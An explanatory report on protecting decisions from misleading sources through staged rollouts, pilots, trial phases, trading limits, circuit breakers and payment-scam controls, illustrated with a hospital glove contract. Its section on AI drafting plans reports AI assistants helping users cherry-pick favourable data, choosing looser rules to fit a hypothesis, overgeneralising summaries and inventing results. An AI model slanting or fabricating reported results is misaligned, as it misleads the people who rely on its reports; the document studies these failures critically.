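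Cloudflare finished its programme in the spring and announced this in *Code Orange* (2026). A new system packages each change of settings and releases it gradually, while software monitors for errors and reverses the change if any appear. For one of its services, Cloudflare sends changes to free customers first, then to others, and moves more slowly with the most critical groups. If a new file is unreadable, its machines keep using the last one that worked. Cloudflare believes the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, but the same accident hasn't yet happened again to test that estimate.

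These tests have the main quality that the hospital's tests need, because they measure whether web pages load, and a well-written memo can't change the result. They also give results within minutes. But a staged release would give no warning of hostile software that, unlike Cloudflare's settings, was designed to run perfectly on the free customers' servers and fail on a chosen date, after it had reached everyone.

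Starting with free customers may also be unfair, because they bear more of the risk. A hospital has to choose which patients get the new gloves first. The safest place to start is where a torn glove does the least harm, such as a clinic that takes blood pressure, but gloves that last ten minutes there may still tear in a four-hour operation. The hospital should therefore try the gloves in demanding uses while the quantities are still small, and keep extra gloves of the old type within reach.

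### Emergencies and rivals who don't wait

Staging takes time, and sometimes the delay does more harm than a mistake would. Cloudflare had a good reason to send its November file everywhere at once, because attackers change their methods quickly. Suppose a new disinfectant would prevent two infections a week in a hospital. If the hospital introduces it ward by ward at an even pace over 12 weeks, about 12 patients will catch infections that an immediate change would have prevented. Those infections are a strong objection to a staging rule, even one meant to protect the hospital from a misleading report.

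The hospital can often shorten the stages instead of skipping them. It could use the disinfectant on two wards on Monday, check for skin reactions and damaged equipment on Tuesday, and supply half the hospital on Wednesday. This would catch the worst problems, though not those that develop slowly. The emergency approval should also expire after a few weeks, so that a rushed purchase has to pass the ordinary test before it becomes permanent.

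An infection-control doctor who has laboratory results and no part in the purchase can judge what counts as an emergency much better than someone relying on a memo marked "urgent". The accident of 5 December also suggests that the emergency route should cover only the urgent change. For example, an urgent order for disinfectant shouldn't include a new stock-control program that the supplier recommends.

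Emergency procedures need practice as well. Cloudflare found that its security tools could lock out the staff who had to repair them, so it set up backup access for 18 important services. More than 200 of its staff took part in a drill in April 2026. A hospital could hold a similar exercise for a weekend when its usual approvers are away, to check whether the remaining staff can buy essential supplies but can't sign a five-year contract.

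Competition creates a slower kind of pressure. The supplier may offer 5% off the £10 million contract if the hospital signs for five years now, and add that another hospital is ready to accept. Refusing would cost the hospital £500,000, which it has to weigh against the risk of a bad contract. It might reasonably take the discount if the supplier is well known and the product is simple, but staging would be worth losing the discount if the supplier is new and nobody can check its claims.

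A business in a fast-moving market may lose customers for good if it tests a product for three months while a rival launches at once. It may do better to speed up the tests than to drop the stages altogether, though managers who have seen this happen will be tempted to drop them. Cloudflare released changes to one service in stages more than 50 times in a week because it could measure the results almost immediately. A hospital can't make infections appear sooner, but it can count torn gloves every day instead of waiting for a quarterly report.

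Hospitals that buy together can also agree to use the same stages, so that a supplier can't pressure one of them by saying that another is moving faster. Competing companies would find this much harder, because each gains by going ahead while the others wait, and competition law may forbid the agreement. In that case, only a regulator could require all of them to slow down.

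## Pilots as tests the source cannot write

A pilot replaces a prediction with a measurement. The glove supplier's bid, the AI-written summary and the account manager's email all contain predictions of how the gloves will perform, and a source can slant any of them. If a few wards use the gloves for eight weeks and nurses count the torn ones, the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the bid was. The committee can turn down the contract because too many gloves tore, without finding out whether the summary was misleading.

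The measurement is useful only if the committee can still act on it. Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots, reserves the word "pilot" for a rigorous early evaluation that finishes while officials can still change the policy. He found well over 100 recent or current trials, but in some cases ministers had already committed to the policy and a pilot had no real chance of affecting it. PIRU, a British health-policy research unit, lists other purposes for pilots, such as starting a change early in a few places or showing others how to make it. A supplier that offers the hospital a place in its "pathfinder scheme" probably has one of these other purposes in mind. The scheme may be useful, but it won't show whether the hospital should buy the gloves.

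A source that can't change how the gloves perform may still be able to change the test. It shouldn't control any of these five parts of the pilot:

| Part of the pilot | What a source could do with it | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of wards | Pick wards where gloves rarely tear | Draw six of the 30 wards at random |
| Measure of success | Count punctual deliveries and ignore tears | Write down a pass mark for tears and deliveries before the pilot starts |
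| Data collection | Record torn gloves as "user error" | Have nurses and warehouse staff who haven't read the bid keep the records |
| Stopping date | Stop after a good week, or carry on until one comes | Stop after eight weeks, whatever the figures |
| Text of the report | Move a bad result to an annex | Have someone outside purchasing write it, with the raw counts on the first page |

### A sound pilot for the gloves

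Suppose the hospital group has 30 wards that use similar numbers of gloves, and six of them switch to the new supplier for eight weeks. At the contract price, their gloves cost about £62,000, which is well under the £500,000 cap and about 0.6% of the contract's value. Staff time is extra. One department in Jowell's survey had spent between 0.5% and 2% of its programme budgets on pilots.

The other 24 wards keep the old gloves, so the hospital can compare the two brands over the same weeks. A comparison with last year's figures would be much weaker. Jowell describes how changes in the national economy undermined a before-and-after evaluation of Jobseeker's Allowance, a British unemployment benefit. A winter flu outbreak could distort the hospital's comparison in the same way, because hurried nurses may tear more gloves of any brand.

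The choice of wards can decide the result. Suppose nurses in ten of the wards do mostly light work and tear 0.5% of the new gloves, while nurses in the other 20 tear 3%. Across all 30 wards about 2.2% tear, so the gloves should fail a test that allows at most 2%. If the supplier picks six of the easy wards, the pilot will measure 0.5% and the gloves will pass. A random draw of six wards would pick only easy ones about once in 2,800 attempts.

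Random choice doesn't solve the whole problem when there are only six wards. The draw has a 31% chance of including at least three easy wards, enough to bring the measured rate below 2%. The hospital can avoid this by drawing two wards from the easy group and four from the demanding one. Someone who knows the work but hasn't seen the bid should sort the wards into groups before the draw.

The nurses' attitudes can also affect the count. Nurses who know that management wants the new supplier may overlook a small tear, and those who dislike the change may record every one. Plain boxes for both brands would help, though experienced nurses will probably still be able to tell them apart.

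Jowell doubts that governments would publish clear definitions of success in advance, because officials would add so many caveats that the targets became meaningless. He suggests instead publishing a timetable for releasing the results, so that nobody can quietly suppress them. Success is easier to define for gloves, which mainly have to stay intact and arrive on time, than for a national policy with many aims and critics. The hospital can therefore write down its pass mark and give a copy to its auditors before the first delivery.

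### When an AI system drafts the plan or reports the results

A busy manager might ask the assistant that summarised the bids to plan the pilot too. The plan could favour the gloves without containing anything a reviewer would find false. For example, the assistant could suggest six wards "with stable staffing and reliable records", which sounds like good practice, but the gloves will pass if those happen to be the quiet wards. It could also propose staff satisfaction as the main measure, or a four-week pilot that ends before the first bulk delivery.

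An assistant with no hidden aim can still spoil a test by helping someone who wants good news. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant for people who run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In some sessions it recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days. It also helped some users who asked whether any seven-day period gave a statistically significant result. If bad gloves have a 20% chance of meeting the pass mark in any one week, they have an 83% chance of meeting it in at least one of eight weeks. The assistant's developers now check finished sessions for this kind of search and for tests that were extended after someone had seen the results.

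*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that AI agents make selective analysis much easier to do and much harder to detect, because they can try many plausible analyses with little effort. If an assistant looks at 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of favouring the new gloves by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The assistant can then present that measure in its report as the natural one to use.

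The evidence on how far assistants will slant results is mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes runs in which researchers told two AI agents to choose whichever of several defensible analyses best fitted a hypothesis. The agents' estimates moved only slightly, but one agent's written verdicts were easier to sway. In one run, it acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary statistic it used, then chose the looser rule. This suggests that the hospital's committee should look at the counts before reading anyone's conclusion about them.

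Summaries also tend to overstate findings. "1.8% of gloves tore in six wards over eight weeks" could easily become "the gloves are reliable in clinical use". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original scientific texts. Even when asked for accuracy, three of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the original texts in 26–73% of cases. Companies have since replaced those models, but the newer models in the sample tended to do worse, so the problem may remain.

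The hospital might also ask an assistant to sort the nurses' written notes into "defective glove" and "user error". *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that when an AI model classifies a study's data, rewording the instructions or slightly changing a setting can reverse the study's conclusion. Writing the analysis plan down beforehand doesn't fully prevent this, because someone could try many instructions and report only the one that gives the desired answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone who reruns the chosen version may get a similar result, which makes it look reliable. It proposes committing to a plan for a model that nobody has been able to try yet. An easier remedy for the hospital is to give nurses a form with a box to tick for each torn glove.

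Sometimes an AI-written report is not based on any data. In early runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI analysts produced confident reports with invented results, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data they were given. The researchers then had another AI system audit each run. The hospital's pilot covers six wards for eight weeks, which gives only 48 weekly totals, so a person can add them up in a few minutes. An assistant can still help with the pilot, for example by looking for weaknesses in a plan a person has written.

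### Why honest pilots mislead

The best evidence on the choice of sites comes from Opower, an American company that mailed households a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours'. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. The letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7% in the first ten trials and by an average of 1.26% in the next 101. Allcott's predictions of the later results from the first ten were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, even after he adjusted for differences such as electric heating. In a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

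Each trial compared its own households fairly, so the problem was where the trials took place. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were keener to join, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many companies also began with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save. That was a sensible way to start, but it made the early results a poor guide to the later ones. The first ten trials were spread around the country, but repeating the experiment didn't remove the bias because nobody had chosen the sites at random. Allcott found that a fairly small number of randomly chosen sites would have predicted the average better than a much larger number that volunteered.

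Allcott describes the same problem in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, and only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. After the trials found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients there, drugs might have been the better choice. A hospital group that tries a new product only in its best-run hospital could similarly overestimate how well it will work elsewhere, even if the supplier had no influence on the choice of hospital.

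Officials sometimes choose favourable sites on purpose. Jowell describes Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid British workers without children, which the government tested in eight areas where it expected the greatest effect. Testing in such areas is a reasonable way to find out whether a policy can work at all, but the results will probably overstate its effect elsewhere.

Even a well-chosen site may give a result that doesn't last. *2017 Klein Lecture* (Al‐Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2020) divides scaling up into three questions: when the evidence is strong enough to act on, how the population differs, and how the situation differs. The first matters because some pilots succeed by luck. Suppose one new product in ten is better than the present one, and a pilot passes 80% of the better products and 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 products, 80 better ones and 45 others will pass, so 36% of those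 that pass are no better than the present one. If the hospital repeats the pilot in other wards and accepts only products that pass twice, that share falls to about 3%, provided the two results are independent.

Conditions can change between the pilot and the rollout even if the product and the patients stay the same. Issues in Science and Technology's *Will It Scale?* compares a programme's loss of effect to the drop in voltage along a cable, with results weakening as the programme moves further from ideal conditions. During the glove pilot, the supplier's representative may visit all six wards to show nurses which size to wear. If the other 24 wards only get a leaflet, more of their gloves will tear. The hospital should therefore ask for the contract's level of support during the pilot and refuse anything extra.

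### What no pilot can show

Rare harms are hard to find in a small pilot. If one patient in 10,000 reacts badly to the coating on the gloves and the pilot covers 600 patients, there is a 94% chance that no one reacts. At the same rate of admissions, all 30 wards would treat about 97,500 patients over five years, and about ten of them would react. Other harms arise only when the hospital expands the scheme. A supplier may be able to serve six wards from its warehouse but not 30, and the old supplier may close its local depot once it loses the hospital's business.

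Some effects take longer to appear than the pilot lasts. Jowell heard of evaluations that wrongly predicted failure because they ended before the policy had time to work. A short test can also wrongly suggest success. An eight-week pilot won't reveal a skin allergy that nurses develop after a year, or gloves that become brittle after nine months in a storeroom. A longer pilot would catch more of these problems, but it would also delay the benefits if the gloves are good.

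A source can also pass any pilot it recognises by behaving well until more is at stake. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to uncover this by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. A glove supplier could do something similar without software by sending its best batch to the six wards.

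The hospital can make the pilot harder to recognise by buying the gloves from a wholesaler's ordinary stock. It should also keep counting after the pilot ends, in unannounced, randomly chosen wards. Neither step guarantees that the good behaviour will last, so a pass shouldn't release the whole £10 million. Jowell warns that a badly designed pilot may be worse than none. A pilot that a deceiver has passed is similarly dangerous, because the committee will trust its result more than it trusted the bid.

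### How clinical trials divide the questions

Drug developers don't expect one trial to answer everything. As *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* explains, Phase I usually tests safety in a small number of healthy volunteers. Phase II gives the drug to a small group of patients to look at its effectiveness and dosage, and Phase III repeats the test on a larger group at the treatment dose. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for 2014 to 2023:

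| Stage | Main question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe enough to go on? | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a larger group? | 55% |
| Regulator's review | Should the company be allowed to sell it? | 92% |

Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. The chance rises to only about 14% after the drug passes Phase I, and to about half after it passes Phase II. According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the figures cover 10,954 development programmes, each pairing one drug with one disease. They depend on the counting method, and companies also abandon some drugs for commercial reasons. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019) used a different and very large set of trial records,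 and several of its results differed significantly from widely cited ones.

Drugs that AI systems helped discover show why passing one test shouldn't count as passing another. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that 80–90% of them succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% succeeded in Phase II. The sample was small, around 60 molecules. One explanation is that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates, but doesn't yet help much with the harder problem of predicting whether acting on a particular biological target will cure patients.

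Drug companies usually pay for their own trials and collect the data, so the source has some control over the test. The protection comes from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which can stop a trial before it begins, examines the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. By the time the regulator decides, companies have dropped most of the drugs that would have failed, so the 92% approval rate doesn't mean that regulators are lenient.

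The hospital could borrow both ideas on a much smaller scale. A few volunteers could wear the gloves for a week to check for skin reactions, and two operating theatres could then try them in long operations. If the gloves passed, the six-ward pilot would test how they hold up in ordinary use and whether the supplier delivers reliably. An infection-control lead from a hospital outside the group could compare the counts with the pass mark and decide whether the contract goes ahead. If dozens of other hospitals already used the gloves, the first two steps would add little, and the group could start with the six wards.

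## What trading limits show

Financial firms use limits much like the hospital group's £500,000 cap. A firm's software blocks any order that is too large, however good the trader's reasons. Regulators often publish detailed accounts of how these limits failed, and those accounts may reveal weaknesses that the hospital group's rules share. The published cases are better evidence of how limits fail than of how often, because nobody writes a report about an order that a limit stopped.

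### From one order to the whole market

| Limit | What it does | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Order check | Rejects an order that is too large or too far from the market price | Trading firm |
| Position limit | Caps what one trader, desk or account can hold at a time | Trading firm or exchange |
| Firm-wide capital threshold | Rejects new orders once the firm's total exposure reaches a set amount | Trading firm |
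| Kill switch | Stops all orders from a program or a firm | Trading firm or exchange |
| Price band | Prevents trades in one share outside a range around its recent price | Exchange |
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all shares after a large fall in an index | Exchange |

Price bands and market-wide halts depend on price movements, regardless of who caused them. The other limits apply to a particular trader, program or firm, so they are closer to the hospital's cap.

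Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used to set the position limits for commodity contracts. Under rules it published in 2025, exchanges set the limits for the most important contracts from July 2026. Exchanges know their markets better than the regulator does, but they also earn more in fees when people trade more.

### Checking the total before the order leaves

The main American rule on limits inside trading firms is Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) adopted as computers took over trading. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to decide beforehand how much total exposure they will accept, both from any one customer and across the whole firm, and to block any order that would take the total higher. They must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier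 ones.

An example from the SEC shows why the total value of orders matters. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a check on single orders would not catch the problem. A threshold of $5 million on the total would stop the program in less than a second.

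The broker has to apply these limits before an order reaches the exchange, because a later check can only find what the firm has already bought. The broker must also control the limits itself, with a narrow exception that lets another registered broker run some of them. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name and relied on the customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. A hospital would be in a similar position if it let a supplier's software restock its shelves and trusted the supplier to keep to a spending limit.

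### A limit that nothing enforced

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, the program that sent its orders to the exchanges went wrong. Knight had by then been subject to the market access rule for about a year.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new software on only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and it never tested the function again. The new software reused an old setting, which switched the function on. The server then kept trading shares for customer orders that Knight had already filled.

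In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not stop them because Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block new orders. The program kept sending orders, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

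Senior staff at Knight detected the problem almost immediately, when they saw the account filling up as the market opened. Most of the harm came while people worked out how to stop the program, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. The staff's monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new trades came from. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the program.

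Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automated emails about the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. In March, the chief executive had signed the annual certificate the rule requires. Because of a drafting error he didn't notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that its controls complied. This was the SEC's first case under the rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle it (SEC, 2013).

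A hospital could make the same mistake if its finance department recorded a £500,000 limit for the glove supplier in a spreadsheet, but the wards ordered through a separate system that doesn't check orders against it. The board would see the limit in every report, even though it wouldn't block any orders. The simplest safeguard is to place a test order above the limit and see whether the system rejects it. Knight's position limits left out orders that were still waiting to trade, so the hospital should also count orders that the supplier hasn't yet invoiced.

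### Warnings that one click dismissed

Citigroup had functioning hard limits on 2 May 2022, but none on the size of a whole trade. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

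The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed, which had failed. The software therefore used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, 65 were hard blocks. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One of these soft warnings concerned the whole trade, which was far above a limit of $100 million, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. The next window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

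The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the original order, while the soft warnings stopped none of it. Another $7 billion failed because of missing data and closed markets. Once trading began, automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

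The loss could have been much larger, but Citigroup's software spread each sale over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader stopped it. The trader discovered the mistake in a separate system that measured the desk's actual risk. One team responsible for watching for such problems was covering for absent colleagues and didn't pass on any of 284 alerts about large orders. Another raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

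Both regulators believed that a hard limit on the whole trade would have prevented the accident. The existing block allowed up to $2 billion for each company, or nearly $700 billion for all 349. Citigroup's New York desk had used a limit on the total since 2013, and London introduced one, at $4 billion, 11 days after the accident. The FCA notes that such a limit also offers some protection against deliberate abuse. The hospital needs that protection more than Citigroup did that morning, when the trader dismissed hundreds of warnings without being urged to.

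Limits can also weaken without anyone deciding that they should. When the Covid pandemic made prices unstable in March 2020, Citigroup raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the accident two years later. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that derivatives traders had changed a limit on automated price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without approval they didn't know they needed. They raised the limit in 31 of those cases.

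In 2021, Citigroup staff switched off a check they considered redundant, and a software bug switched off several others with it. The trading program later sent more than a million orders for a single share. The monitoring staff received no alert because the control that should have sent one was off.

The hospital should therefore notify someone outside the purchasing department whenever its cap changes. A temporary increase, such as one for a flu epidemic, should end on a fixed date unless the board renews it. Repeating the test order after each software update would show whether the cap still works.

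### Limits too high to stop anything

A hard limit does little if it is far above any sensible order. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so one order could have equalled 63 days of normal trading. For some trading strategies, Merrill Lynch had set limits as high as 25 million shares, which it cut to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

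The SEC blamed these controls for at least 15 disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes one from April 2013, when Merrill Lynch used the wrong program to sell 381,020 shares in Qualys, a software company, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. The lowest limit on most orders of that type was 5 million shares, so the order could have been 13 times as large and still passed. The firm periodically reviewed its controls and concluded that they were working as expected, but it didn't ask whether the limits were low enough to be effective.

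Merrill Lynch settled the case for $12.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. Its representative said that exchanges had cancelled the mistaken trades in most instances and that the firm knew of no client who had been harmed, according to Fox Business' *Merrill Lynch to Pay $12.5 Million Fine for Mini-Flash Crashes*. The cancellations may well have limited the damage, but they were not the result of Merrill Lynch's own limits.

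The hospital's £500,000 cap has a similar weakness when it is the only limit. At the contract price, an average ward uses about £5,600 of surgical consumables a month. If a misleading stock report led a ward manager to order far too much, the cap would allow an order that lasts more than seven years. The hospital therefore needs lower limits for smaller buyers, based on what they normally order.

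The hospital could start with a limit of twice the ward's highest monthly spending in the past two years, then count how many of last year's honest orders that limit would have blocked. Staff will soon demand exceptions if it would have blocked dozens. If it would have blocked none, the limit may be well chosen or useless, and testing it on invented orders five or ten times the normal size would help to show which.

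### False trades that hide real ones

Nobody at Knight, Citigroup or Merrill Lynch was trying to get round the limits in these cases, but Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, deliberately evaded limits for more than two years. In January 2008 he built up a €49 billion bet that share prices would rise, although his desk's risk limit was €125 million.

The limit applied to the desk's net position, which is purchases minus sales. Suppose a trader buys €1 billion of shares and records a sale of €1 billion of the same shares. The net position is zero, while the gross position, which adds the two together, is €2 billion. The bank has little to lose from price changes if both trades are real, but if the sale is fictitious, it has €1 billion at risk while its records still show a net position of zero.

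Kerviel's manager properly checked the net position against the limit, according to *Mission Green* (2008), the report by Société Générale's internal inspectors. The check didn't help because fictitious trades offset the real ones. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades that Kerviel had entered and then cancelled. He often chose trades that would start well in the future, because banks don't usually confirm those with the other party until a few days before the start. This let him cancel each one before anyone checked it and replace it with another.

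When colleagues asked questions, he gave false explanations and on seven occasions used forged emails. Control staff usually followed their procedures but seldom looked further than they required. Nobody had to check cancelled trades, trades with late start dates or positions with a very high face value. In late 2007 a futures exchange asked about his strategy and mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours, but his direct manager didn't react.

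The bank finally discovered the fraud while checking how much capital it needed to cover the risk of other parties failing to pay. It sold the positions over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits the trader had hidden in 2007.

The bank was investigating itself, and Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing. A French court convicted him in 2010. In 2016, an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's failings. Whatever his managers knew, the limit was only as reliable as the trade records.

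In a hospital, the offsetting entry would probably be a saving. A memo could describe the £10 million contract as costing "£400,000 net of expected savings", which would fit under the £500,000 cap. The hospital should count the full £10 million, because that is what it is legally committed to, and judge the £9.6 million of savings separately, because they are a prediction, possibly one that the source wrote. It should also look into orders that someone repeatedly cancels and replaces, particularly just before a check.

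Gross limits have a drawback in trading, because banks often hold real positions that offset each other, and a gross limit can prevent them from reducing their risk. Regulators can set both net and gross limits. Since October 2025, India's market regulator has limited one firm's intraday positions in share-index options to 50 billion rupees net and 100 billion gross. Hospitals rarely have purchases that truly cancel out, so a gross limit is much less of a problem for them.

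### When people rush to act before a halt

Price bands and market-wide halts, often called circuit breakers, give people time to find out why prices are moving. In the United States, most large companies' shares can trade only within about 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

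A halt can also make a fall worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, models a market in which optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. Nobody can sell during a halt, so investors who have borrowed cut their holdings before it begins to avoid being trapped with large losses. Their selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile. In the model, the prospect of a halt therefore makes prices more likely to fall far enough to trigger one, which economists call the magnet effect.

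China's experience fits this theory. From January 2016, its exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and closed for the day when it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in all. The regulator suspended the system from the next day and acknowledged a magnet effect.

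The halts may not have caused the falls on those two days, since investors were already worried about China's economy and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The two halt levels were also very close together, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry before the second. In March 2020, American share prices fell far enough to trigger the 7% halt on four days, but never reached the 13% level. Widely spaced limits may therefore cause less of a rush, though four days are too few to be sure.

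European Union countries had until September 2025 to adopt rules requiring exchanges to publish the principles they use to set trading halts. Publishing these principles helps investors trust the system, but it may also help them predict when a halt will stop them from selling.

A hospital could create its own magnet effect by announcing that it will freeze all purchases for the rest of any month in which spending reaches £5 million. Once spending reached £4.5 million, ward managers would order early to avoid running out, and their orders would trigger the freeze. A supplier could encourage this with an email warning that "the freeze is expected on Thursday". The hospital could avoid most of the problem by stopping only the purchases that look wrong and guaranteeing essential supplies.

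### Purchases, news stories and votes

These limits work partly because trading has features that many other decisions lack. Suppose a local newspaper's editor, relying on an AI-written summary of leaked complaints, publishes a story that the hospital's gloves are unsafe. Suppose also that a regional health board reads an AI-written briefing and votes to close the hospital's emergency department.

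| | Share trade | Hospital purchase | News story | Vote to close a department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single unit | Money | Money for the price, but not for injuries or leaked records | None, though the number of readers is a rough substitute | Money for the budget, but not for patients' longer journeys |
| Time until results appear | Seconds | Weeks to years | Hours for an obvious error, perhaps never for a slant | Years |
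| Identified parties | Each order carries the broker's identifier | The hospital knows the supplier and the approver, but may not know which AI tools they used | The newspaper knows the editor, but perhaps not who or what shaped the summary | The minutes record who voted, but perhaps not who or what shaped the briefing |
| Cancellation | Exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades | The hospital can end the contract on its terms and may be able to return unused goods | The newspaper can publish a correction, but people have read the story | The board can vote again, but staff may have left |

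The harm from trading is harder to undo and to measure than the table suggests. Although Knight's mistake was obvious, the exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks, so it had to sell the rest of its unwanted shares at a loss. Measuring in money also misses some of the harm, such as the worse prices other investors got while Knight's program was trading.

The hospital purchase comes closest to a trade. It has a price, a named supplier and a payment system that can block an order, so the hospital can copy the hard limits, the checks on where those limits are set and the rule of counting gross amounts. It can't copy the price band, because it has no market price that would show within seconds that a glove contract is bad. The closest substitute is the nurses' count of torn gloves, which takes weeks to become reliable, so the hospital has to rely more on a low cap than a trading firm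 does.

A newspaper has no natural way to cap a story's reach. It could show the story to a tenth of its online readers at first, but any of them could copy it within a minute. The lesson from Knight is more useful here. If the newspaper requires a lawyer to clear serious accusations, its publishing software should block such a story until the lawyer has cleared it. Unlike the Citigroup trader, the editor who wants to publish it shouldn't be able to click past the block. The drawback is that this would also delay a true warning about dangerous gloves. The lawyer should also read the original complaints instead of the summary.

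A limit on a vote has to apply to what happens afterwards. The health board can't close 5% of an emergency department to test whether the briefing was right, but it can control how fast the closure becomes hard to reverse. It might send ambulances elsewhere at night for three months while keeping the staff and equipment, and require another vote before anyone sells the building. The finance office should hold back the money for the later steps until that vote. The board also shouldn't offset a predicted saving of £8 million a year against the harm from the closure, because the saving may never appear and patients will have longer journeys either way.

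## Bank limits and delays against scam payments

In most of the trading cases, a program failed or someone made a mistake. Payment scams are a closer comparison for the hospital group, because someone has deceived the bank's customer into wanting to make the payment.

In a typical case, a caller claims to work in the bank's fraud department and tells the customer to move her savings to a "safe account", which the caller controls. She logs in, passes every security check and confirms the payment. Banks call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam. British consumers lost £460 million to APP scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

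Passwords and codes don't stop these scams, because they show who is paying but not why. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) reports that account takeovers are now negligible in India and that victims themselves authorise most fraudulent payments. Reported payment fraud there still rose from 5.5 billion rupees in 2021 to 229 billion in 2025.

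A bank can see the amount, account number and name on a payment, but not what the caller told the customer. It can ask what the payment is for, but fraudsters often coach their victims to lie, and some customers insist on paying even after a clear warning. Banks therefore also limit what a payment instruction can do, just as the hospital caps an order without judging the summary behind it.

The comparison has limits. The hospital has a better chance of recovering its money, because a glove supplier has an office and assets, while a fraudster usually disappears with the payment. But the hospital may never find out that it chose the worse gloves, whereas the bank's customer eventually notices that her savings have gone.

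Hospitals can also fall for ordinary payment scams, such as an AI-written email saying the glove supplier has changed banks. Businesses and other organisations in Britain reported losing £76 million to APP scams in 2025.

### Caps, delays and refunds in four countries

| Measure | Kind of protection | What triggers it | Must the bank suspect fraud first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Delay of up to 72 extra hours | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty | Yes |
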